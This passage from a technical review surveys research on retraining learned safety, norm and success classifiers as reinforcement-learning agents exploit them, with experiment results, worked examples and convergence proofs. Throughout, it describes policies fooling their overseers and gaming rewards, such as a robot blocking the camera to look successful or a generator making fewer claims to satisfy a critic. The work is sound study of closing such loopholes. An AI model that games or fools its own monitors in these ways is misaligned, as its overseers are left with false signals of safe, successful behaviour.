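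Several newer methods retrain the overseer as part of training the agent. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) describes the one closest in structure to adversarial retraining. Its algorithm repairs the agent together with a safety critic, a learned model that predicts whether a state is safe, so that the critic recognises newly found counterexamples.

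Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, retrained a classifier of unsafe states in every round. They ran the current policy, had a simulated evaluator label the runs that contained enough unfamiliar states, retrained the classifier on all the labels so far, and updated the policy. With a simulated running robot, the final policies broke a speed limit on 0.06% of steps. The best run of a standard method that knew the true rule broke the limit on 0.42% of steps but earned about a third more reward. On a task with a boundary, policies trained with the classifier committed violations on 1.9% of steps, compared with 0.4% for policies trained with the true rule.

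The classifier's errors in that method tend to be false alarms. The evaluator often labels a whole run, and every state in an unsafe run is then labelled unsafe. A harmless state that appears mostly in unsafe runs therefore looks like a violation. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough data, all the errors are false alarms, so a policy that stays within the learned limit also stays within the true one. But the proof assumes that the labelled data cover every state, and a policy finds loopholes in the states they don't cover.

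To test the finished classifier, they also froze it and trained a differently built robot against it from scratch. On one task, the new robot violated the rule on 0.18% of steps when trained with the classifier and 0.63% when trained with the true rule, though it earned about a quarter less reward with the classifier. The classifier therefore still worked against a newly trained policy, at least in three runs.

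The most thorough recent experiment is by Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*. Their labels say only whether the agent has broken a hidden limit by a certain point in a run. The classifier has to work out which steps were responsible, so it gives each step a factor f between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

estimated chance of no violation so far = f₀ × f₁ × … × fₜ

A step that makes a violation much more likely gets a low factor f. The cost of a step is −log f, which is near zero for harmless steps, and the policy learns to earn reward while keeping the total cost within a budget. Periodically, the method obtains labels for the runs on which the classifier's estimate is least certain and retrains the classifier on the old and new labels together.

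Low and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated robot tasks with limits on speed or position. The true limit was a total cost of 25 per run, and the average cost of the final policies stayed below it on all 12. A simpler classifier, also trained from such labels, exceeded the limit on seven. On four tasks they repeated the experiment with a classifier that had no training at all at the start:

| Task | Cost, pre-trained classifier | Cost, untrained classifier | Change in reward |
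|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 19.5 | 17.7 | −8% |
| HalfCheetah | 22.4 | 22.9 | −18% |
| AntRun | 21.4 | 23.5 | −15% |
| CarRun | 23.3 | 22.3 | −2% |

This is good evidence that retraining on an agent's own behaviour can work. An untrained classifier has no information about the limit, so everything it learned came from labels collected during the agent's training. However, none of the experiments froze the pre-trained classifier, which was already 89–97% accurate, so they don't measure how much retraining adds to a good classifier.

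An average below the limit can also include repetitions that exceeded it. With a budget of 1,000 labelled runs, the average cost was again below the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks. But on one task, it was 22.1 with a standard deviation of 17.7 across eight repetitions. Because costs can't be negative, a spread that wide means at least one repetition exceeded the limit.

Wrong labels affected some tasks more than others. When Low and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, the average cost for a hopping robot rose from 18.0 to 33.9, while three other tasks stayed within the limit. With 20% flipped, three of the four exceeded it, two of them only slightly. This matters for norms because people disagree about them more than about a robot's speed.

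They also ran a small study in which a person watched 100 runs per repetition and marked whether the simulated robot fell over within 150 steps. The resulting policies stayed upright in 20 of 30 test runs, compared with 15 for the method of Chirra and colleagues and 10 for the simpler classifier. The study had no task reward, so a policy could never gain by falling over, which means the study didn't test whether retraining closes loopholes.

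Unlike the loop, both of these methods label unfamiliar or uncertain behaviour and add the acceptable cases to the data along with the violations. This should help with false alarms, such as the one that kept the delivery robot off the footpath. But neither method looks specifically for violations that the classifier has confidently passed.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* reports that, for language models trained in clinical counselling and creative writing, retraining the reward model on exploits already found did not prevent further exploitation. By contrast, adding separate penalties and updating them during training allowed longer training and produced better responses. Reward models rank whole responses, so this result may not carry over to a classifier that enforces a single rule.

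### Social norms

In the robot experiments, a simulator can readily determine exactly whether a limit has been broken. Low and colleagues also assume that the labelling rule stays reasonably constant during training and that nothing the agent does later can undo a violation. Both assumptions are doubtful for norms, because people's tolerance shifts and an apology sometimes makes up for a rude remark.

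Researchers working on agents and social norms have studied other questions. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) studied whether useful norms emerge among agents that each have a classifier sorting observed behaviour into approved and disapproved, and a motive to punish as the group does. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses a lightweight classifier of norm violations in simulated groups of agents, and compares its verdicts with those of a language model that applies detailed rubrics. In *NormGym*, language-model agents had to learn unfamiliar norms by interacting with others. They learned only from their own violations, not from watching other agents break or follow the norms.

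None of this work appears to have run the full loop on a classifier of social norms over several rounds. It is therefore unknown whether the number of loopholes would fall with each round, or how much acceptable behaviour the classifier would come to forbid.

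## Which states should be labelled, and who can supply the labels?

Repeated retraining has been used for longer in robotics, where the classifier judges success instead of norms. A success classifier takes a state as input, often a camera image, and estimates the probability that the task is done. The robot's reward is usually the logarithm of that probability, so there is no separate task reward. Policies exploit the classifier by reaching states that it wrongly rates as successes. These false successes correspond to a norm classifier's missed violations, and real successes rated as failures correspond to its false alarms.

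### Labelling every visited state as a failure

The cheapest labels come from a blanket rule. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE), treat every state the policy visits as a failure, so nobody has to label anything during training. The user supplies examples of the finished task beforehand, such as images of a block at its goal. The method then repeats three steps:

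1. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
2. Train the classifier to tell the user's examples from the recorded states.
3. Train the policy on the reward from the updated classifier.

Suppose the robot learns to fool the classifier by blocking the camera with its gripper. It will do this often, so the blocked view enters the data many times as a failure. The blocked view never appears among the user's examples, so the next classifier gives it a low probability.

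A short formula shows what the classifier learns. Assume that each training batch holds equal numbers of examples and visited states. Let e be the share of the examples that fall on a given state, and v the share of the policy's visits that do. The best possible classifier then outputs

e / (e + v).

For the blocked view, e is zero, so the output is zero no matter how convincing the image looked before. A real success that makes up 10% of the examples and 1% of the policy's visits gets an output of 0.91. If the policy improves until 10% of its visits are to that state, the output falls to 0.5, still well above the blocked view's zero.

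The arrangement resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces samples such as images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software package for training robots, describes the policy as the generator and the classifier as the discriminator. VICE gives its classifier the fixed form p/(p + π), where π is the probability that the policy assigns to its action and p is a learned estimate of success. The policy trains on p, not on the classifier's output.

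Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained only once, on success examples and states from a random policy. In one simulated task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. On average, the robot ended about 0.6 metres from the goal with VICE, and 2.7 to 3.9 metres from it with the classifier trained once, depending on how they defined the objective. VICE also beat training on the true success signal in this task and in a pushing task, probably because the true signal is zero almost everywhere, while the classifier's estimate rises as the robot gets closer. But VICE needed between 500 and 10,000 example states per task.

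### When the policy really succeeds

The blanket rule becomes less accurate as the policy improves. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied this in a grid world where an agent follows written instructions such as "go to the yellow key". They used a related method that trains a discriminator to distinguish the agent's whole episodes from an expert's demonstrations. Once the agent often succeeds, the remaining differences are mostly irrelevant quirks of the demonstrations, and the discriminator learns those.

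The standard method solved none of the four levels. Removing the agent's successful episodes from the negative examples cut the data needed for learning by at least a factor of ten. That filter uses the true reward, so it helps diagnose the problem but isn't a practical solution. The practical remedy pairs each episode with an instruction that the agent was not following. For example, walking to a yellow key is almost certainly a failure at "pick up a box". A second discriminator penalises the agent for exploiting errors in the first. With both changes, success rates approached 100%.

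*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) instead treats the policy's episodes as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Such methods usually need an estimate of the share of successes, and that share changes throughout training.

Automatic negatives can also cause trouble early on. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, describe a maze with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. A classifier can separate the goal from the visited states perfectly by giving every visited state a probability near zero, and the policy then has no hint of which way to go. Their remedy fits the classifier twice for each state, once with the state added as a success and once with it added as a failure:

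estimated success = a / (a + b)

Here a is the probability of success in the first fit, and b is the probability of failure in the second. For an unfamiliar state, both fits can match the added label, so the estimate is near 0.5. For a state the policy has visited many times, one added success can't outweigh all the failures, so the estimate stays low. This draws the robot towards places it hasn't tried. With a norm classifier, the same calculation would discourage the policy from exploring, because it would penalise every unfamiliar state with a violation probability near 0.5.

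The blanket rule also suits robots better than norms because nearly every state a robot visits while learning to shelve a book really is a failure. Under the same rule, a policy that violates a norm in 1% of its states would supply 99 wrong labels for each right one. The formula e/(e + v) suggests that the classifier can still work despite these wrong labels if the examples of acceptable behaviour cover everything acceptable that the policy does. But acceptable behaviour that nobody included has an e of zero, so the classifier would treat it exactly like a violation.

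### Asking about the likeliest success

A person can correct some of these labels if the questions are few and well chosen. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) had the robot show its user one image at fixed intervals and ask whether the task was done. Each time, the robot showed the state that the classifier rated most likely to be a success out of all those visited since the last question.

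Textbooks on active learning more often recommend asking about the most uncertain case. Suppose a robot is learning to push a mug onto a coaster and has visited five kinds of state since the last question.

| State | Estimated success | Truth | Order if likeliest success comes first | Order if most uncertain comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper blocks the camera | 0.97 | Failure | 1 | 4 |
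| Mug on the coaster | 0.90 | Success | 2 | 3 |
| Mug halfway onto the coaster | 0.60 | Failure | 3 | 2 |
| Mug touching the coaster | 0.50 | Failure | 4 | 1 |
| Mug far away | 0.02 | Failure | 5 | 5 |

A policy trained on these estimates learns to block the camera. Asking for a label on the state rated most likely to be a success reveals this with one question. Retraining then lowers the estimate for the blocked view, so the robot's best remaining option is to put the mug on the coaster.

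The uncertainty rule's first two questions are about a mug beside the coaster or halfway onto it. Both answers make the classifier more accurate, but the robot keeps blocking the camera because that still scores highest. In a real run, hundreds of states may have estimates near 0.5, and the rule may never select the exploited one. Singh and colleagues report that the uncertainty rule worked poorly in practice, but give no figures.

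They tested the method on a real robot arm, with 80 success images per task. VICE here means their version, adapted to learn with less time on the robot.

| Task | Questions | Robot time | Frozen classifier | VICE alone | Questions alone | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
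| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The person labelled between 0.2% and 0.4% of the states. In the labelling-cost formula from the previous section, choosing states well lets a person look at far fewer of them for each useful error. However, each entry is based on ten test runs, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

Contrary to what the mug example suggests, the combined method adds only the person's "success" answers to the data. VICE already labels every visited state as a failure, so a "failure" answer adds nothing. These automatic labels deal with false successes, while the person's answers correct real successes that VICE had mislabelled.

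The wrong automatic label stays in the data but has little effect. In the mug task, a state confirmed as a success is one of at most 105 positive examples, and by the end of training it is also one of about 6,200 negatives. If batches are balanced and we ignore similar states nearby, the formula gives that state a success probability of about 0.98.

### The same rule for norms

For these robots, the classifier's estimate is the whole reward, so the policy is trained to reach the state the classifier rates highest. A norm classifier's rating by itself is a poor guide to which states to label, because the state it rates most likely to be acceptable may be one in which the agent does nothing. The equivalent rule is to label, among states with a high task reward, those the classifier rates most likely to be acceptable.

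Ranking states by r − λp does roughly this. In the earlier post-office example, with λ at 10, a clerk standing idle gets no reward and has a violation probability of 0.01, which scores −0.1. Waiting for the customer to finish with the form scores 5.5. Snatching it with a friendly greeting scores 8, so a person working down the list would see that state first.

The basic loop labels a random sample of the states that pass the filter. Labelling the top-ranked states instead should find counterexamples with fewer labels. But finding no violations among n top-ranked states doesn't support the estimate that at most about 3/n of the rest are violations, because that estimate requires a random sample. Engineers could retrain on ranked states and use a separate random sample to decide when to stop.

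Neither draw would find the false alarm on the footpath in the delivery robot example. A person could find such errors by checking the unlabelled routes that the classifier rejects, starting with the highest task reward. After the second retraining in that example, they would check the hospital ward first and the footpath second.

Reddy and colleagues asked users to label several kinds of imagined behaviour. Some was behaviour the reward model rated highest, included to catch exploits. Some was behaviour it rated lowest, which adds clearly unsafe examples that a cautious policy would rarely produce. The rest was behaviour on which several copies of the model disagreed, or behaviour unlike anything already labelled. Novelty helps most early in training, before the disagreement becomes informative. The imagined behaviour has to be realistic enough for a person to judge, and a setting in the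 method controls the trade-off between realism and informativeness.

### A discriminator for musicians

Researchers have since extended automatic negatives from robots to generative models. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to play chords under a live melody that it can't see in advance. Learned models scored how well the chords fitted the melody, and the policy exploited them by repeating a few simple chords that are harmonically safe but dull to play with.

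Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that learns to tell the policy's chord sequences from those in human songs. It sees only the chords, without the melody. The policy receives

fit with the melody + rule penalties − log(1 − D)

where D is the discriminator's estimate that the sequence came from a human song. This is closer to the position of a norm classifier than VICE is, since the learned judgement of acceptable output sits beside a separate task reward.

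A discriminator that learns too fast gives every output a score near zero, which leaves the policy with no signal for improving. After a warm-up, Wu and colleagues therefore updated the discriminator only when the policy's recent average for the last term exceeded 1. For a single sequence, this corresponds to a D of about 0.63. They updated the discriminator 67 times over 1,000 policy updates.

Adding the discriminator raised the average diversity score on test melodies from 20.9 to 25.5, over three training runs with it and three without. The human accompaniments scored 27.9. The share of time in which the melody note belonged to the chord rose slightly, from 47.7% to 49.7%, so the extra variety did not make the accompaniments less harmonious.

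Twelve experienced musicians then played with three anonymised systems and gave the new one the highest average ratings on all three questions. It beat an earlier reinforcement-learning system by a statistically significant margin on speed of adaptation and the player's sense of control. One musician complained that the earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

The user study doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect, though, because the earlier system was also trained on one collection of songs instead of three and lacked a term that encourages varied output. The simulations include a version that differs only in lacking the discriminator's reward, so they can isolate its effect.

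When Wu and colleagues removed the hand-written rule penalties, the policy began producing sequences that weren't valid chords, even though the discriminator was still in place. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output fixed this. Doubling the weight on the discriminator's reward made the chords fit the melody less well. If a norm can be written as a simple rule, keeping the rule is probably safer than expecting a discriminator to learn it.

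### A critic that chooses the check

Some outputs are too long or complex for one label. A biography may contain 30 factual claims, and checking all of them for every draft takes a lot of work. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, a second language model that reads each output and names the one check the output is most likely to fail. An external validator then carries out that check. The critic earns a reward if the output fails, and the generator earns one if it passes.

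Let R(c) be 1 if the output passes check c and 0 if it doesn't. The method relies on the fact that an output is fully correct only if the lowest R(c) over all checks is 1. A perfect critic would therefore need to test only the check with the lowest R(c).

When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies, RLAC raised the share of correct claims from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every claim reached 86.7% and used 439,000 validator calls, compared with about 77,000 for RLAC. The validator used in training also produced the final scores, so the comparison can't reveal validator mistakes that the generators learned to exploit.

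RLAC also directly compares a frozen critic with one that keeps training. In code generation, the critic tried to write tests that the program would fail. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the share for the critic that kept training stayed above 39%. In biographies by a smaller model, freezing the critic produced a slightly higher share of correct claims (82.5% against 81.7%), but the generator achieved this by making fewer claims. It made 17.8 correct claims per biography, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with the critic that kept training.

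The validator matters at least as much. When random labels replaced its verdicts, the smaller model finished with 60.7% of its claims correct, down from 61.9% at the start. Training on a learned reward model without a validator gave mixed results. For the larger model, the share of correct claims rose in eight-sentence biographies but fell from 69.6% to 65.4% in four-sentence ones.

Singh and colleagues' robot asks for labels on the states its classifier rates most likely to be successes. The policy is exploiting that same classifier, so the errors that matter are among its confident approvals. RLAC's critic can look for the most likely failure instead because it is separate from the reward and learns from verified failures of the current generator. Selecting the states a norm classifier rates most likely to be violations would mostly return violations it already detects.

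For norms, the approach depends on whether the issue the critic flags can be checked. A program can check whether a message discloses a customer's address, but not readily whether it is condescending.

### Collecting the hard cases beforehand

Much of robotics still uses frozen classifiers, with some success. Luo and colleagues offer VICE as an option in their package, but they used ordinary success classifiers for the two tasks with learned rewards. The trained robots succeeded in all 100 trials of each task.

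In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) prepared such a classifier for four assembly tasks, including inserting memory modules into a computer's motherboard. For each task, an operator steered the robot and held down a button whenever the task was complete. This produced about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images. The operator deliberately included near misses, such as a module only partly inserted, seated unevenly or touching the wrong slot. The researchers then froze the classifier and gave a reward only when its estimate exceeded 0.85. The final policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of test runs.

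These results show that a frozen classifier can be good enough, but they don't measure how much the near misses helped. The experiments compared controllers and ways of guiding the robot, but didn't vary the classifier. An operator also watched the training and overrode the policy when it went wrong, which would have interrupted many exploits. The tasks were also narrow, since the robot already held the part and its starting position varied by only 2 centimetres in each direction. An engineer can list most of the ways to almost insert a memory module, but would struggle to list all the ways to be rude to a customer.

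### What each source costs and gets wrong

| Source of labels | Cost in these experiments | Error it tends to introduce |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25 to 75 answers per robot task | Mistakes and disagreements, and gaps where nobody asks |
| Demonstrations or examples | 80 images per task with questions, 500 to 10,000 states without | Acceptable behaviour that is missing looks like a violation |
| Model judges and validators | 38,000 to 77,000 automated calls per model in RLAC's biography tests | Wrong approvals that the policy can learn to exploit |
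| Automatic negatives | No labelling, but repeated retraining | Acceptable behaviour enters the data as a violation |

The costs come from different tasks and aren't directly comparable, but the label sources also lead to different kinds of error, which matters more. Automatic negatives and incomplete demonstrations mostly produce false alarms, which reduce task reward and can help create loopholes. A model judge's wrong approvals are more dangerous, because the policy gains from finding them and retraining on the judge's labels teaches the classifier the same mistake. Labels inferred from disagreement between reward models carry the same risk.

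People also make mistakes, such as the wrong labels in the Road Runner data, but they can investigate a strange case before labelling it. Their time is probably best spent reviewing high-reward behaviour that both the classifier and any model judge have approved, because if they review only what the judge flags, they will never see the violations it misses.

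## When is repeated retraining guaranteed to converge?

Even if every label is right, a loop of training, labelling and retraining may not converge, and convergence can mean three different things. In the weakest sense, the search no longer finds a loophole. In a stronger sense, the policy is safe, meaning that it never commits a violation. In the strongest sense, the classifier is correct about every state and action.

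These claims can come apart. The delivery robot's final policy was safe, for example, but its classifier still wrongly rejected the footpath.

### Halving the candidates

The simplest proof assumes that the norm is one of a finite list of candidate rules. Suppose there are 1,024 candidates, and the classifier forbids an action whenever at least half of the remaining candidates do. If the policy finds a violation that the classifier allows, more than half of the remaining candidates must also allow it. Those candidates are wrong and are removed. At most 512 candidates remain after one counterexample, 256 after two, and one after ten. That last candidate must be the true rule, so there can't be an eleventh counterexample. With m candidates, there can be at most log₂ m counterexamples.

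This is the halving algorithm. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) gives the same bound for a game in which an adversary chooses the cases, so the bound also holds when a policy finds the cases, however good it is at finding them. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related model that Angluin introduced in 1988. A learner proposes a rule, and the environment either accepts it or returns a counterexample. In adversarial retraining, the policy and the labeller together act as the environment.

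The bound requires the true rule to be on the list and every label to be right, since one wrong label can permanently eliminate the true rule. It holds however well the policy searches, because a poor search only makes the loop stop sooner. The loop therefore always reaches a point where it finds no loophole, but this doesn't guarantee that the policy is safe or that the classifier is correct. For the policy to be safe, the search must find a loophole whenever one exists, and λ must be high enough to deter the violations that the classifier catches. For the classifier to be correct, the search would also have to find false alarms and missed violations that earn nothing, which a policy trained for reward doesn't look for.

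Retraining can remove every loophole and still leave a classifier that is stricter than the norm. Suppose a hospital lets delivery robots drive at up to 300 millimetres per second, but the engineers know only that the limit is a whole number from 1 to 1,024. The robot earns more the faster it drives. The first majority vote among the candidate limits passes speeds up to 512, so the robot drives at 512. The labeller marks a violation, which rules out every limit from 512 upwards. The next vote passes speeds up to 256. The robot drives at 256, the labeller finds no violation, and retraining stops. No loophole remains and the policy is safe, but the robot drives 44 millimetres per second below the limit, and further rounds would not correct that.

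The vote also matters because engineers usually retrain one network of a fixed design, and a vote among many such networks isn't itself a network of that design. Braverman and colleagues show how slow learning can become when the classifier must be one of the candidates. Their example, inverted to suit norms, has 1,024 actions, only one of which is permitted, and 1,024 candidate rules, each permitting a different action. In each round, the classifier permits one action, the policy takes it, and the label rules out only that candidate. Finding the correct rule takes 1,023 rounds in the worst case. A vote would end the search at once, but only by forbidding every action, because 1,023 of the 1,024 candidates forbid any given one.

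Every wrong classifier in this example makes two errors, passing a forbidden action and rejecting the permitted one. If the loop returned one of these errors at random, it would return the permitted action half the time. That action identifies the correct classifier, so the loop would need about two counterexamples on average. Braverman and colleagues prove a more general result for environments that would return the same counterexamples if the classifier and the true rule swapped places. With a suitable learning method, the expected number of rounds then grows only in proportion to the Littlestone dimension, a measure of the list's complexity that never exceeds log₂ m. A reward-seeking policy doesn't meet this condition, because it returns missed violations and never false alarms. This is another reason to label some of the behaviour that the classifier rejects.

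None of these numbers is of practical use for a neural network. A network with 100 million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 1.6 billion possible settings, so the halving bound allows 1.6 billion counterexamples, and taking a vote over all those settings is infeasible. For infinite lists, Braverman and colleagues give an example in which no fixed bound holds even when the counterexamples are random. The proof's requirement that each new classifier fit all earlier counterexamples does carry over to real classifiers, so an error that the loop has corrected cannot return.

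### How the loop can go round in circles

Without that feature, the loop may never end. In the post-office clerk example, λ is 10, snatching a form earns a reward of 10, and waiting earns 6. Suppose there is also a second violation, lying about the closing time, which earns 9, and the engineers train each new classifier only on the latest counterexample. Each classifier then assigns a probability of 0.9 to the violation in that counterexample and zero to everything else.

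| Round | Classifier trained on | Snatching | Lying | Waiting | Policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | 10 | 9 | 6 | Snatching |
| 2 | Snatching | 1 | 9 | 6 | Lying |
| 3 | Lying | 10 | 0 | 6 | Snatching |
| 4 | Snatching | 1 | 9 | 6 | Lying |

The policy alternates between the two violations forever, because each round of retraining closes the loophole the policy is using and reopens the other. This happens even though the labels are correct and the policy always finds the best option.

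Training on both counterexamples ends the cycle. Snatching then scores 1, lying scores 0, and the clerk waits. Averaging the penalties of the last two classifiers also works here, since each violation gets an average probability of 0.45 and the scores become 5.5 and 4.5, both below the 6 for waiting. With more loopholes, however, averaging lowers the penalty for each violation. If three classifiers each recognised a different violation, snatching would get an average probability of 0.3 and a score of 7, and the clerk would snatch again. Training on all the counterexamples together avoids this, provided the classifier can learn them all at once.

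*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar problem in a system that infers an unstated limit by comparing its own policies with an expert's. On one small grid world, updating the learned limit from only the newest policy did worse than updating it from a mixture of past policies, and was "prone to divergence and cyclic behavior". On an easier task, balancing a pole on a moving cart while staying on one side, both methods converged quickly. Using only the newest policy therefore risks cycling but doesn't always cause it.

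### A game between a policy and a constraint

A real classifier has too many possible settings for a vote, so researchers have turned to the theory of repeated games. The clearest results concern inverse constraint learning, in which a program infers a rule from demonstrations by an expert who obeys it. The learned constraint corresponds to the norm classifier, and the task reward is known.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with an agent that looks for the shortest path across a grid. In the first round the agent goes straight to the goal, but the expert took a detour, so the program infers that the straight path crosses a forbidden area. The agent then finds the next-shortest path, the program marks part of that path as forbidden too, and this continues until the agent's path matches the expert's.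 The method assumes that an expert who gives up reward does so because of the rule, so nobody has to label the agent's behaviour.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat this as a game between a policy player and a constraint player, which are simply the two halves of the training program. A constraint c gives each state and action a number from −1 to 1, with high numbers for violations. Let J(π, r) be the expected total reward of a policy π over an episode of H steps, J(π, c) its expected total under the constraint, and D the demonstrators' policy. In each of N rounds:

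1. The policy player finds the policy πᵢ with the highest reward among those that satisfy J(π, cᵢ) ≤ J(D, cᵢ). In other words, πᵢ may violate the current constraint no more than the demonstrators do.
2. The constraint player picks the next constraint to make J(πⱼ, c) − J(D, c), added up over all past policies, as large as possible. A further term in the formula keeps the choice from swinging too far between rounds.

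The constraint player thus looks for the rule that best separates everything the policies have done so far from what the demonstrators did. (Kim and colleagues write T for both N and H.)

The proof relies on a quantity called regret, which compares the constraint player's choices with the best single choice in hindsight. Let

ℓᵢ(c) = [J(πᵢ, c) − J(D, c)] / H

be the amount per step by which the policy of round i violates c more than the demonstrators do. Let ĉ be the constraint with the highest total of ℓᵢ(c) over all N rounds, which is known only once the rounds are over. The average regret is

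ε = (1/N) Σ [ℓᵢ(ĉ) − ℓᵢ(cᵢ)].

In the cycling clerk example, the average regret never shrinks. Suppose each episode has one step, and a constraint gives 1 to an action it forbids and 0 to any other. In every round the policy uses the violation that the current classifier allows, so ℓᵢ(cᵢ) is always 0. A constraint forbidding both violations would have scored 1 every time, so the average regret is 1 however many rounds are played. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret tends to zero as N grows, whatever the policies do. The constraint player's rule in step 2 is such an algorithm because it considers all past rounds and changes its choice gradually.

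### The theorem and its proof

Let c⋆ be the true constraint. Kim and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 assumes that c⋆ belongs to the class of constraints the constraint player can choose from, and that the policy player solves its problem exactly. Then in at least one round the policy πᵢ satisfies both

J(πᵢ, c⋆) − J(D, c⋆) ≤ εH  and  J(πᵢ, r) ≥ J(D, r).

This policy earns at least as much as the demonstrators, and its total violation exceeds theirs by at most εH.

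The part about reward holds because the demonstrators' own policy always meets the condition J(π, cᵢ) ≤ J(D, cᵢ). The policy player could have chosen that policy in any round, so the one it did choose earns at least as much reward as the demonstrators' policy.

The part about safety takes four steps.

1. In hindsight ĉ is the best constraint in the class and c⋆ is in the class, so the average of ℓᵢ(c⋆) over the rounds is at most the average of ℓᵢ(ĉ).
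2. By the definition of regret, the average of ℓᵢ(ĉ) equals ε plus the average of ℓᵢ(cᵢ).
3. Each πᵢ violates cᵢ no more than the demonstrators do, so ℓᵢ(cᵢ) is never above zero.
4. The average of ℓᵢ(c⋆) is therefore at most ε. Multiplying by H gives

(1/N) Σ [J(πᵢ, c⋆) − J(D, c⋆)] ≤ εH.

The numbers in an average can't all be larger than the average, so at least one round meets the bound, which completes the proof. The published version of this last inequality (equation 19) swaps the two terms inside the brackets, which would bound how much safer the policies are than the demonstrators. The theorem needs the order given here, which follows from the earlier steps.

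In an episode of 1,000 steps, an average regret of 0.01 allows 10 more units of violation than the demonstrators commit. Standard no-regret algorithms guarantee an average regret that falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing that excess to 1 unit would take about a hundred times as many rounds. Experiments usually run for ten or twenty rounds, so this theorem probably doesn't explain any success they have.

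The theorem guarantees that some round is good but doesn't identify which one, and the last round could be the worst. Kim and colleagues' algorithm returns the constraint that does best on validation data. Alternatively, an operator could draw one of the N policies at random before each episode. The last inequality is about the average over rounds, so it applies directly to this mixture. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove a guarantee for such a mixture in the related problem of learning a reward from demonstrations. However, the mixture is safe only on average and may include a few bad policies.

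Reinforcement learning rarely finds the best policy, but the proof doesn't require exact policy optimisation. Each policy need only violate the current constraint no more than the demonstrators do, and earn at least as much reward. Ren and colleagues relax the assumption similarly for learned rewards. In their theorem, the policies need only do as well as the expert on average over the rounds, and any shortfall adds to the bound. With a weaker search, however, the guarantee covers only the policies that took part. If someone freezes the chosen constraint and trains a stronger policy against it, that policy may find a loophole that the weaker ones missed.

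The assumption about the class of constraints is harder to relax. If no constraint in the class matches the true one, step 1 fails. The theory also requires any blend of two constraints in the class to be in the class, which is generally untrue of fixed-size neural networks.

### When the last policy is guaranteed

Gaurav and colleagues prove that the last policy their idealised algorithm produces behaves just like the expert, assuming that rewards aren't negative, that there are finitely many policies, and that no other policy earns exactly what the expert does. The algorithm keeps every past policy and picks the constraint to raise the violations of whichever one violates least, while keeping the expert within a fixed budget.

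The loop stops when a round finds no new policy, which must happen eventually if there are finitely many policies. Suppose it stops at a policy other than the expert's. Every policy found so far then earns more reward than the expert's, because the expert's policy was always allowed and the algorithm chose another. Now consider a constraint that counts reward itself as the violation, scaled so that the expert exactly uses up the budget. Every policy found so far exceeds this budget, so the algorithm would have ruled out the last one instead of stopping there. The last policy must therefore be the expert's.

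The imagined constraint "earn no more than the expert" also shows that a safe policy is weak evidence that the classifier has learned the norm. This constraint reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly, but it contains nothing about the norm and would be useless on another task.

The number of policies is finite but may be enormous, so the proof gives no useful limit on the number of rounds. For their experiments, Gaurav and colleagues replaced the search over individual past policies with a weighted mixture of them, which is easier to compute. This removes the guarantee, but they report that the method still converged in practice.

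### The ant and the maze

Kim and colleagues tested their game on the ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. The hidden constraint was a speed limit in one task and a requirement to stay on one side of a slanted line in the other. Each task came with 20 demonstrations from policies trained with the true constraint. The constraint player could choose only linear functions of speed in the first task and of position in the second, so its options already had the same form as the true constraints.

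The figures are averages over three training runs. Reward and violations are differences from the demonstrators.

| Task | Round | Error in learned constraint | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position | 10 | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Speed | 1 | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed | 10 | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |

The extra rounds helped. On the speed task they removed about nine-tenths of the excess violations, though the ant still broke the limit slightly more than the demonstrators did. On the position task the first policy was safe but so cautious that it gave up a lot of reward, and later rounds corrected that. Kim and colleagues also implemented a method that estimates the constraint only once, from a broad collection of high-reward behaviour. Its violations exceeded the demonstrators' by 1,958 on the position task and 135 on the speed task.

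These results are good evidence that repeated rounds can find a simple rule of known form, but weaker evidence about loopholes, partly because every round started by training the policy to imitate the demonstrations. This saves computation but may keep the policy away from strange behaviour that a search from scratch would find.

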